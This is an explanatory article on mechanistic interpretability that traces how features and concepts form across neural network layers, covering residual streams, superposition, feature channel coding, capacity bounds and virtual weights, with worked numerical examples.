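# How concepts and features form across the layers of neural networks

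## What it means for a feature to form

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts until the outputs are good. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people choose how a network learns but not what it learns.

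Researchers find signals inside trained networks that follow recognisable properties of the input. In an image classifier, one number may rise whenever the picture contains a dog's snout, and in a language model, another may rise whenever the current word is plural. In the oldest account of where these signals come from, they build up from simple to complex, layer by layer. According to Barez and colleagues, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the inside of an image classifier called AlexNet in 2014 and found edge detectors in the early layers and detectors for increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues turned this account into a research programme with *Zoom In*, which claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. A circuit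 here is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation.

If the claim about circuits is right, we should be able to trace a feature in one layer to the features in earlier layers that the weights combine to form it. The question is whether this works in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and in particular whether those features come from the layer immediately before.

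### One sentence through one layer

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero, so the neuron outputs zero unless its weighted sum is large enough.

A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to the list at each position. It does so in two parts. The attention part moves information from other positions, in most language models only earlier ones, into the present one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately and sends it through a row of neurons. With h for the list of numbers that enters the layer at one position, the layer computes

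h_next = h + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each part of each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by input weights and "writes" to it by adding a result. The MLP reads h plus the attention output, so its input already includes what the attention part of the same layer added.

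Take the sentence "The parents are". It comes from a grammar test that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran on a language model, which receives "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". Real residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, but three invented numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Let the first number say how plural the current word is, the second whether the word "the" has just opened a noun phrase, and the third whether the word is a plural subject. (This is crude grammar, but it will do.)

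At the position of "parents", the layer receives (2, 0, 0) because the word's embedding already marks it as plural. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in the attention part, brings in information from "The" and adds (0, 1, 0), making the running sum (2, 1, 0). A neuron in the MLP has input weights (1, 1, 0) and bias −2, so its total is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Because this is positive, the neuron fires at strength 1, and its output weights add (0, 0, 3) to the running sum. The layer's output is therefore (2, 1, 3).

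With "The parent", the total would be 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. With "parents" but no "The", the total is 0, so the neuron again outputs 0. The third number is therefore positive only when "The" and "parents" occur together, and a later layer can use it to raise the score of "are" above that of "is".

### Features, concepts and crowded layers

That third number is a feature, which is a property of the input that a network represents by a measurable internal signal. The signal is usually a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces for a given input. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers. In the example it lies along a single coordinate, but it could also combine all three. A concept is a feature whose content a person can name, such as "plural subject" or "capital city". Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any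 reusable unit of information, whether or not people can describe it. The narrower definition is more useful because it leaves open whether networks also compute with features that nobody can name.

"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because it makes a mixture of cat and car as much a feature as cat is. The second, any property humans understand, is too narrow, because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. They used the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

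Their formula for a linear representation is less contentious. If feature i has direction W_i and is present with strength x_i, the activations are the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … over all features. Only this last step has to be linear, so the feature itself can be a complicated function of the input, as "plural subject" was. This format suits layer-by-layer construction well because a neuron whose input weights line up with a feature's direction can pick out that feature in one step. There is also evidence for linear representations, such as a singular-plural direction that Elhage and colleagues say earlier researchers found in word embeddings.

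Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons or dimensions, by giving features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied it by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

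Overlap makes the features in the pentagon interfere with one another. Suppose each arrow has length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is on at strength 1, each neighbour reads 0.31 and the other two features read −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false positive ones but also lowers the true reading to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same trade-off in general terms. This correction fails when two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1. Their arrows add up to one that points exactly at the corner between them, so after the bias and ReLU, the network gives a positive reading for the absent feature and zero for both of the present ones. Superposition is therefore useful only when most features are off most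 of the time.

Features crowd each other much less in a space with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Transformers need these extra directions because many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Storing features is also easier than computing them. The 2026 review cites a result of Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family has to be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

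*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that if a network uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Some neurons must then be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports an early count of about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that features outnumber neurons. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own.

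Researchers try to undo the mixing with two tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reproduce a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP's computation, again with a few active features at a time. Its features therefore describe what the MLP does to its input, while an SAE's features describe what a layer contains. Neither tool gives a definitive list of features. When researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match, according to Barez and colleagues, so a finding that a feature appears at layer 12 partly reflects the particular dictionary used.

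### Three questions behind one word

"How does this feature form?" can be a question about computation, about depth or about training, and the answers can come apart.

The question about computation is which operations turn existing signals into the new one as the model processes a single prompt. For "plural subject", these operations were carried out by one attention head and one neuron.

The question about depth is at which layer the feature first becomes readable. Researchers usually answer it with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a property from a layer's activations. But a property can be readable before the network has computed it. In the earlier example, the running sum was (2, 1, 0) before the neuron fired. A probe that adds the first two numbers gets 3 for "The parents", 2 for "parents" alone, 1 for "The parent" and 0 for "parent" alone. With a threshold of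 2.5, it detects plural subjects perfectly, although the network has not yet combined the ingredients and nothing downstream can depend on the combination. A probe can also succeed at layer 13 just because it could at layer 12, even if layer 13 contributed nothing, since what a layer writes stays in the residual stream until another layer removes it.

The weights 1 and 1 and the bias −2 came from training. Over many thousands of steps, a procedure called gradient descent nudged every weight in the direction that reduced the model's errors, until it arrived at these values. The parts of a circuit that runs from the bottom of the network to the top don't necessarily form in that order.

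According to the adjacent-layer account, a layer's features come mainly from features written by the layer just before it. This is a claim about computation, so evidence of the other two kinds can support or undermine it only indirectly.

### How much the adjacent-layer account claims

The account comes in three strengths, and people who agree on the slogan may well disagree about which one they mean.

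In its weakest form, the claim is that a layer computes its features from whatever is in its input. The architecture nearly guarantees this, because a layer has only its input and its own weights to work with, though the numbers it computes may not split neatly into features. In a plain stack of layers without a residual stream, this would be enough to show that features are built from the previous layer's output, since that output is the layer's only input. In a transformer it shows very little, because the input to layer 20 is a sum of 39 terms, made up of the embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to 19, and only two of those terms come from layer 19.

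A stronger version is that the layer immediately before wrote most of the relevant inputs. This can be tested, because a neuron's weighted sum splits into one term for each output added to the stream. With w for the neuron's input weights and h for the stream, and ignoring a normalisation step that rescales the whole stream before each part reads it, the sum is: w · h = w · embedding + w · (each earlier output). The simplest test is whether the two terms from the previous layer make up most of the total. A better one is whether they account for most of the change in the total between inputs that have the feature and inputs that lack it, since a large term that never varies doesn't help the neuron distinguish them. The toy example fails wherever it is placed in the network, because the previous layer supplied neither input: "plural" had been in the stream since the embedding, and the information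 about "The" came from the attention part of the same layer.

The strongest version adds that the units being combined are individual neurons. Superposition gives a reason to doubt this, and for some years most researchers did. Arora and colleagues tested it on four kinds of agreement sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. They measured how few neurons had to keep their real values, with all the others set to their averages, for the model to still prefer the correct verb. They counted neurons inside the MLP, before the output weights mix them; counting coordinates of the MLP's output made the circuit about a hundred times larger. With an improved method of ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough for a nearly perfect score, which is as compact as a circuit made of SAE features. This removes one objection to treating neurons as the units, although agreement templates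 are simple and regular, and the neurons in a compact set may not have one meaning each.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same model without choosing a task beforehand. They ran ten million prompts, looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together, and then ablated neurons in those groups by setting them to zero. One group of nine neurons, spread over the first seven layers, detects the plural ending -s. Without them, the model continues "Finally, some NGOs" with "leaders" instead of "are", as though the last word had been "NGO".

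The six neurons in a second group favour words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing them drastically changed the model's predictions on most prompts, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far the predicted probabilities move) of 4.99. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, gave a median of only 0.053.

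This is good evidence for neurons as units but rather poor evidence for adjacency. The six neurons sit in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, and removing any one of them does almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". If the neurons formed a chain, with each depending on the one before it, removing one would do more damage. So the strongest version can be right about the units even where the intermediate version looks wrong about the layers. Such groups also don't account for most of what the model does. At least one layer's contribution had an explanation of this kind on 10.3% of fresh prompts. The remainder may reflect computations spread over many neurons, or groups that the search missed.

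Four other accounts compete with the two stronger versions:

- A layer may draw directly on what a much earlier layer wrote, through what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.
- Attention may bring in the ingredients, or the finished feature, from other words.
- Several layers may each supply part of one feature, a possibility that cross-layer transcoders, a variant of the transcoder, build in from the start.
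- Each layer may only refine, by a small amount, a feature that already exists.

All four are compatible with the weakest version, and with each other.

### Whether there is always a feature to find

Every version above, as people usually describe it, has features as both inputs and outputs. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questioned that assumption in 2024. Smith accepted that networks represent many things by directions, but challenged what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that networks compute only with directions and that each direction stands for something a person can name. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely.

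One of Smith's examples is the counter in a program loop. The program cannot run without it, yet it corresponds to nothing in the input or the output, and only someone who already understands the program could say what it is for. Another argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it in any particular place. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a search through thousands of positions, without the reason being stored in any one part of it. Smith also objected that saying a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" does not explain how it does so. A detector for the letters of the alphabet and a detector sensitive to grammar could both carry that label, though they would be built from quite different things.

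These arguments show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Smith did not expect to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Barez and colleagues list the objection alongside experimental counterexamples to purely linear features, and conclude that the linear picture is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Smith's doubt is also hard to test, because a researcher who finds no parts they can name in a computation cannot easily tell whether it has no distinct parts or has parts that nobody has named yet.

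How much the adjacent-layer account assumes depends on how one phrases it. One can measure the share of a neuron's input that comes from the previous layer without naming any features. But the claim that a layer combined "plural" with "start of a noun phrase" is true only if the network really has those features.

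## Combining features from the layer below

The adjacent-layer account began with image classifiers, which are still the easiest place to check it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1, a network that names the main object in a photograph. Window detectors in the previous layer excite this neuron when they fire near the top of its patch of the image, and wheel detectors excite it when they fire near the bottom.

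### Reading weights as a recipe

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every location in the image. The connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is therefore a small grid of weights, for example five by five, with one weight for each position of the earlier neuron relative to the later one. If we know what the earlier neuron detects, the grid shows where that feature adds to the later neuron's input (positive weights) and where it subtracts from it (negative weights). The car neuron, for example, has positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so an image with wheels above windows gives it a smaller total input than one with windows above wheels.

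The clearest example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curve in a particular orientation and gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along a curve and slightly negative or zero around it, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short matching pieces all along the curve. Weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at these points. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to follow this description, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, because a wrong description would probably have produced a bad detector. They could not explain a long tail of smaller weights.

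Features can be combined over several layers. InceptionV1, for example, has separate detectors for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. These two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Detectors for parts of heads also influence the later neurons through more direct routes that bypass the left-right distinction.

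InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so the previous layer is the only place to look for ingredients. If a layer needs a wheel signal from three layers back, the layers in between have to pass it on. The glossary of *Zoom In* even defines circuits so that connections join only adjacent layers. The essay is therefore good evidence that people can read the weights between neighbouring layers, but it can't tell us whether a network with a choice of sources would build its features this way. (The word "layer" is also a little generous here. Many of these neurons sit behind an extra step that squeezes the previous layer's output into fewer channels and applies a ReLU, and the published grids multiply the two sets of weights together as if that ReLU were absent.)

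In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. Olah and colleagues took this as an example of superposition. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two don't appear together, but the weights become much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

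### Features as sets of neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, proposed a mechanism in which this spreading is normal and does no great harm. They call it feature channel coding. Each feature has a code, which is a set of neurons in its layer. Every input that the feature depends on connects to all the neurons in the set, and each of these neurons computes the same function of those inputs. Let x3 be 1 when input feature 3 is present and 0 when it is absent, and likewise for the others. For the feature "x3 and x6", the function is

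ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1)

which equals 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. A later layer detects the feature by checking whether the whole set is active.

The repetition is useful only when codes share neurons, since otherwise one neuron per feature would be enough. Suppose code A, for "x3 and x6", consists of neurons 4 and 10, and code B, for "x2 and x4", consists of neurons 4 and 7. All weights are 1 and all biases are −1. Neuron 4 belongs to both codes, so it computes ReLU(x2 + x3 + x4 + x6 − 1). The next layer averages the outputs of the neurons in each code and counts the feature as present if the average exceeds 3/4.

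| Inputs present | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 10 | Average of code A | Average of code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and x6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 and x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 and x6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |

In the third row, neuron 4 fires although neither feature is present. Relying on it alone would cause a mistake, but the other neurons in both codes are inactive, so both averages stay at 1/2 and the next layer correctly detects neither feature. Neuron 4 is polysemantic, and nobody could tell what it means by looking at it alone, but each of the two sets of neurons has a clear meaning.

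The method fails in the last row. With three inputs present, neuron 4 reaches 2 and raises the average of code B to 1, so the next layer wrongly detects "x2 and x4". Longer codes help because each shared neuron has less effect on the average. If each code had three neurons and they still shared only one, the false reading would be 2/3, below the threshold. Such codes therefore require that few features be present at once and that each code be long enough that no single shared neuron changes its average much.

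### Codes in trained networks

A handmade example shows that the scheme can work. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron to test whether gradient descent finds it. They split the inputs into eight random pairs, and the network had to output "true" whenever both inputs in at least one pair were on. They trained it on 30,000 examples, each with two to six inputs on.

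The raw weights looked like noise until the researchers placed the columns of weights for paired inputs next to each other and kept only the neurons with positive weights to the output. In every remaining row, the two members of each pair had almost the same weight. The pair x3 and x11, for example, had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the pair x9 and x13 to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 was part of four different codes. Two inputs from different pairs, such as x3 and x4, both had positive weights only to neurons 0 and 4, whereas x3 and x11 shared six neurons.

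The trained network also had neurons that the handmade scheme lacks. These neurons, which Adler and colleagues call negative witnesses, have negative weights to the output, so their firing is evidence that the answer is false. Their input weights tend to have opposite signs for the two members of a pair. If both members are on, their contributions cancel, but if only one is on, the neuron can fire and lower the output. For example, neuron 3 has positive weights from both x3 and x4, so it fires when those two are on and offsets the stray signal from neurons 0 and 4. When x3 and x11 are on, the negative weight from x11 largely suppresses neuron 3.

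With eight pairs and 16 neurons, each pair could have had its own neuron, but the codes still overlapped. Adler and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this happens because overlapping solutions greatly outnumber non-overlapping ones, so gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping solution and stay there.

Because paired inputs have similar weights, one can recover the hidden formula without running the network. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every first-layer weight, which removes the sign differences in the negative witnesses, and matched each input with the one whose column of weights correlated most strongly with its own. They tried this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. The method recovered the pairs almost perfectly when a network had seen enough examples to do well on new ones. It relies on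 knowing that the formula consists of pairs and what each input stands for.

A task closer to vision gave a similar result. The network received a row of 128 pixels, each on or off, and had to detect whether four consecutive pixels were on. It had 128 hidden neurons and reached 99% accuracy on new examples. Adler and colleagues counted a neuron as coding for a starting position if it had positive weights from the four pixels beginning there and a positive weight to the output. Together, 70 neurons coded for all 125 starting positions, with about 13 neurons per position. Every coding neuron had a negative bias, as an AND requires.

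The researchers then ignored the output neuron and tried to find the runs of four by checking which codes were fully active. Over 50 training runs, this method gave the right yes-or-no answer more than 92% of the time and identified exactly the right positions 82.6% of the time, although the training labels did not include positions. The trained network itself made errors on about 1 or 2% of examples, so the codes explain much of its behaviour but not all of it. Part of the gap comes from the negative witnesses, which the decoding procedure left out.

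A network does not always compute a formula the way a person would. In another test, the formula was an AND of several ORs, and the natural layered solution would compute the ORs first. The network instead checked that no pair had both members off, which is logically equivalent. Its hidden layer contained codes for "both off", with negative weights to the output, so a researcher searching that layer for the ORs would not have found them.

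### When the codes run out

To compare the codes with chance, Adler and colleagues switched to formulas whose clauses are ANDs of four inputs chosen from 32. They varied the number of clauses from 2 to 64 and the hidden layer from 16 to 64 neurons, and tested ten random formulas for each setting. For every clause, they counted the neurons that had positive weights from all four of its inputs and a positive weight to the output. With 64 neurons and 4 clauses, there were about 14 such neurons per clause. Random signs would give about 2, because roughly half the neurons have positive output weights and four random signs are all positive one time in sixteen.

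As the number of clauses grew, each clause had fewer coding neurons. Errors began when the number per clause dropped below a value between 1.5 and 2. For all three network sizes, this happened roughly when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. The number of clauses with no coding neuron rose along with the error, so the networks didn't seem to have another method.

A short calculation gives nearly the same limit. Let n be the number of neurons, ℓ the number of inputs and k the number of clauses. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, which makes nℓ/4 useful weights. Each coding neuron uses up four of them per clause, so the average number of coding neurons per clause is at most about

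nℓ / 16k

When every quantity in the formula is 32, the result is 2, which matches what the trained networks reached. The formula cannot be a strict ceiling, because it assumes that clauses never share a weight. For more than 64 clauses, it gives a smaller number than random signs would. It also implies that doubling the inputs would double the number of clauses a layer can handle, but this is untested because the whole series used 32 inputs.

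Adler and colleagues also reversed the experiment, holding the number of clauses at 64 while enlarging the hidden layer. The error fell as codes became more frequent. They present this as a mechanical explanation of a scaling law, the regular improvement of networks with size. This is plausible for these small networks, but the evidence is a correlation. A more direct test would be to damage the codes for chosen clauses and check whether the network fails only on those clauses.

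The codes appear early in training, well before the network can use them to answer correctly. In a network with 32 neurons and 4 clauses, the number of coding neurons rose sharply before the end of the first pass through the data and stopped rising after the second. At that point the error was still around 55%. It disappeared only after the negative witnesses had settled into a better pattern, in which one input of a clause has a positive weight and the other three have negative weights. With weights of 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, such a neuron is silent if all four inputs are on and fires if the first is on and at least one of the others is off.

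### Splitting a weight matrix in two

In these experiments each input had its own coordinate, so the codes were visible in the weights once somebody sorted them. Inside a deeper network, the inputs to a layer are themselves spread over shared neurons, and the weights look scrambled even after sorting. Adler and colleagues propose to treat each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices:

W ≈ C D

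The decoding matrix D takes the previous layer's activations and estimates how strongly each of that layer's features is present. The coding matrix C sends each of those features to the codes of all the new features that depend on it. If the previous layer has 100 neurons and 1,000 features and the present layer has 100 neurons, D has 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and C has 100 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product is an ordinary 100-by-100 matrix, in which the 1,000 features are no longer visible. The bias and the ReLU then carry out the logic.

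This is the most explicit form of the adjacent-layer account. Each row of C specifies a combination of features, so anyone who could recover C would know which features of one layer produce which features of the next.

The codes in C are hard to recover from the trained weights W. Adler and colleagues recovered them for a first layer whose inputs they had mixed themselves, by sending the 16 inputs through a fixed matrix E before the trained layer. If D undoes the mixing, then W E ≈ C D E ≈ C, and multiplying W by E did reveal the codes. But both of their mixing matrices were square, so the 16 features had 16 dimensions and were not in superposition. In later layers, researchers have no known E to multiply by, and a ReLU sits between one layer's C and the next layer's D. Adler and colleagues leave recovery in later layers open but suggest that a sparse autoencoder could supply the missing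 directions.

They came closest to a second layer with a network that had several outputs, each with its own formula over the same inputs. With two outputs and 16 clauses in total, a hidden layer of 32 neurons got both answers right 97.3% of the time, and with three outputs and 24 clauses it got all three right 95% of the time. Most neurons coded for a single output and nearly ignored the others. With four outputs and 32 clauses, as many as there were neurons, about a third of the answers were wrong.

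All of this concerns small networks with yes-or-no inputs, mostly with one hidden layer. In a transformer, the factoring would also reveal less about how each layer builds on the one directly below. D would decode the residual stream, which holds features from every earlier layer, so C would show which features combine to form a new one, but not which layer each came from.

### How many features a layer can compute

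The networks with four-input clauses began to fail once there were as many features as neurons, so they are weak evidence for computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network that does seem to compute in superposition. It has 50 neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, only about two of which are active at a time. An earlier version of this task had misled researchers. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the advantage of the network trained on that version came from a side effect of its design, which mixed the inputs into the targets, and the network lost its advantage when the mixing was removed.

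Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing. With the usual squared error, their network computed half of the outputs well and the rest not at all. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes more heavily than many small ones, and it computed all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To check that the set of active neurons identifies the input, they took the activation strengths produced by one input and placed them on the neurons that encode another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the one for the second input.

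This result independently supports the view of features as sets of neurons. It does not depend on using an exponent of 4, since every exponent tried above 2 gave a similar solution. All outputs were too small, at about 81% of the correct value, which limits the leakage between overlapping codes. But each output depends on a single input, so the network has overlapping codes without combining features, and combining features matters most for the adjacent-layer account.

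*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among m inputs. Using one neuron per pair takes about m²/2 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons that connect to both inputs in a pair estimates their AND. Other active inputs disturb some of those neurons, but the disturbance mostly averages out if few inputs are on at once.

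The required width then grows only as a power of log m, divided by the square of the permitted error ε. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. These results are about very large m, and in practice the logarithmic factors matter a good deal. The first result contains the eighth power of log m, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that for a million inputs this is about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons. If we take the formula at face value and set its unknown constant to 1, a permitted error of 0.1 multiplies the 25 billion by 100, giving 2.5 trillion neurons, which is more than one per pair.

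Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose a network with 1,000 inputs must be able to compute any ordered list of 1,000 ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. Each place in the list can hold any of 499,500 pairs of inputs, so the weights need about 18,900 bits to distinguish all the possible lists. At eight bits per weight, that is about 2,400 weights, or one square matrix with 49 neurons on each side. In general, M such features need on the order of M log M bits. A network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight therefore needs at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

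Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √M log M neurons, and makes no errors when at most two inputs are on. Each additional active input roughly doubles the required width. For inputs that take part in few features, they use the codes described earlier, one per output feature. Under that scheme, an input that takes part in very many features would have positive weights to almost every neuron. They therefore assign codes to such inputs instead and read each AND from the neurons where the codes of its two inputs overlap, much as Hänni and colleagues do.

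The all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues can be narrower than the lower bound seems to allow because the two results concern different tasks. "All pairs" is one fixed, regular function that takes few bits to specify, whereas an arbitrary list of pairs takes many. It is unclear which case a language model resembles, but its store of learned facts and word combinations looks more like an arbitrary list.

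Both the theorem and the packing formula for trained networks tie capacity to the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit's bound would still allow thousands of features in a layer of a few hundred neurons, far more than the number at which the trained networks failed. The proofs don't guarantee that gradient descent finds such efficient weights. Capacity also depends on the bias. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives how many features a layer can handle for a given width and number of active features. It finds that for ANDs, setting the bias at the midpoint reduces a capacity of m features to about the fourth root of m, so a layer that could have handled a million features would handle about 32.

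### Noise, and features that nobody uses

Small errors in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can grow. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating layers that compute new ANDs with layers that only push each feature's value back towards 0 or 1. A network built this way can imitate a logical circuit on all but a negligible share of inputs. For a circuit with m signals per level, of which at most s are on at once, a width of roughly m^(2/3) s² is enough, with twice as many layers as the circuit has levels.

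If real networks work like this, tracing a feature back one layer would often turn up a noisier copy of the same feature, and the features it was built from would be two layers back. There is a little evidence for this kind of noise removal. Hänni and colleagues mention follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which slight changes to the activations hardly altered the output. This would be expected if later layers correct small errors, but they call the evidence weak, and other explanations are easy to think of.

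Their paper also explains why it matters how well a layer represents the features that the next layer combines. They call a feature ε-linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activations is always within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. Neurons in the next layer can combine such features using a bias and a ReLU. A weaker condition is that some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, even if only slightly. Two features can both meet this weaker condition even though no MLP layer can produce activations in which their AND meets it. So even if linear probes detect each of two concepts perfectly at layer 12, layer 13 may not be able to combine them.

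Probes can also find combinations that the network doesn't use, as in the example of "The parents". Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable from its output, with small error. A probe that finds "city and in Texas" at some layer of a language model may therefore have found only one of the many combinations that any wide layer makes readable. Ruling this out requires changing the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

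### Which feature belongs to which object

Every scheme so far adds up the features that are present. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) pointed out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a plain sum leaves out how those features relate to each other. If a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, a duck on a capybara has the same sum as a capybara on a duck. Adding an "on top of" vector doesn't help, because it is the same in both scenes. No later layer can determine from this sum alone which animal is on top.

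The car detector in InceptionV1 avoids the problem because position is built into its grid of weights. A transformer's MLP has no such grid, so its single input vector has to represent both the features and their roles.

One solution, which researchers have proposed many times under different names, is to transform each item according to its role before adding. With x for the upper animal and y for the lower one, the network stores

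Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed matrices. If they are random rotations, "duck on top" and "duck underneath" have nearly perpendicular directions, and a neuron can respond to one without the other. Attention heads do something similar when they bring in information from other words, because each head applies its own matrix to what it moves, although the analogy is loose. These matrices discard a good deal of the information, and nothing ensures that different heads write in clearly different directions.

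This solution uses up space, since every concept needs a direction for each role. It also makes recipes harder to read. Wattenberg and Viégas predict that a sparse autoencoder would list the transformed versions as separate "echo features", without showing that they stand for the same concept. A researcher who knew only the ordinary duck direction might find that a neuron has almost no weight along it and conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to ducks, even though it responds strongly to ducks on top.

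A network could also have a separate feature for each combination, such as "duck on capybara". But m concepts form about m² ordered pairs, which runs into the capacity limits above, and many combinations would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find. A network could instead link concepts with a temporary tag. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by Feng and Steinhardt on language models, where two words count as belonging together if a certain part of their vectors, the tag, nearly matches. The tag can be effectively random and differ between sentences, so it has no fixed meaning that a list of features could include.

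Wattenberg and Viégas worked mostly with idealised examples and left open how often real networks use these methods. They suggest a test for the matrix version. If a single transformation maps many features in a model's dictionary onto near-duplicates of those features, the duplicates are probably echoes.

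## Routes around the previous layer

All the layers of a transformer share the residual stream, so a neuron in layer 3 can act directly on a neuron in layer 20. In InceptionV1, the layers in between have to relay the signal.

### Virtual weights

Let neuron A, in some layer, have output weights u, and let neuron B, in a later layer, have input weights w. Both u and w are lists with one number for each dimension of the stream. When A fires at strength a, it adds a u to the stream. By the time B reads the stream, it contains a u plus everything else that the embedding and the other parts of the model have written, which we can call r. Ignoring normalisation, B's total before the bias is

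w · (a u + r) = a (w · u) + w · r

The number w · u says how much B's total rises for each unit of A's activation, just as an ordinary weight would. Elhage and colleagues, who described this in 2021, call it a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it anywhere and we have to work it out by multiplication. Multiplying the whole input matrix of the later layer by the whole output matrix of the earlier one gives the virtual weights for every pair of neurons at once. The number of layers in between doesn't appear in the formula. (Some virtual weights are accidents of crowding, so a large one does not prove that the connection matters.)

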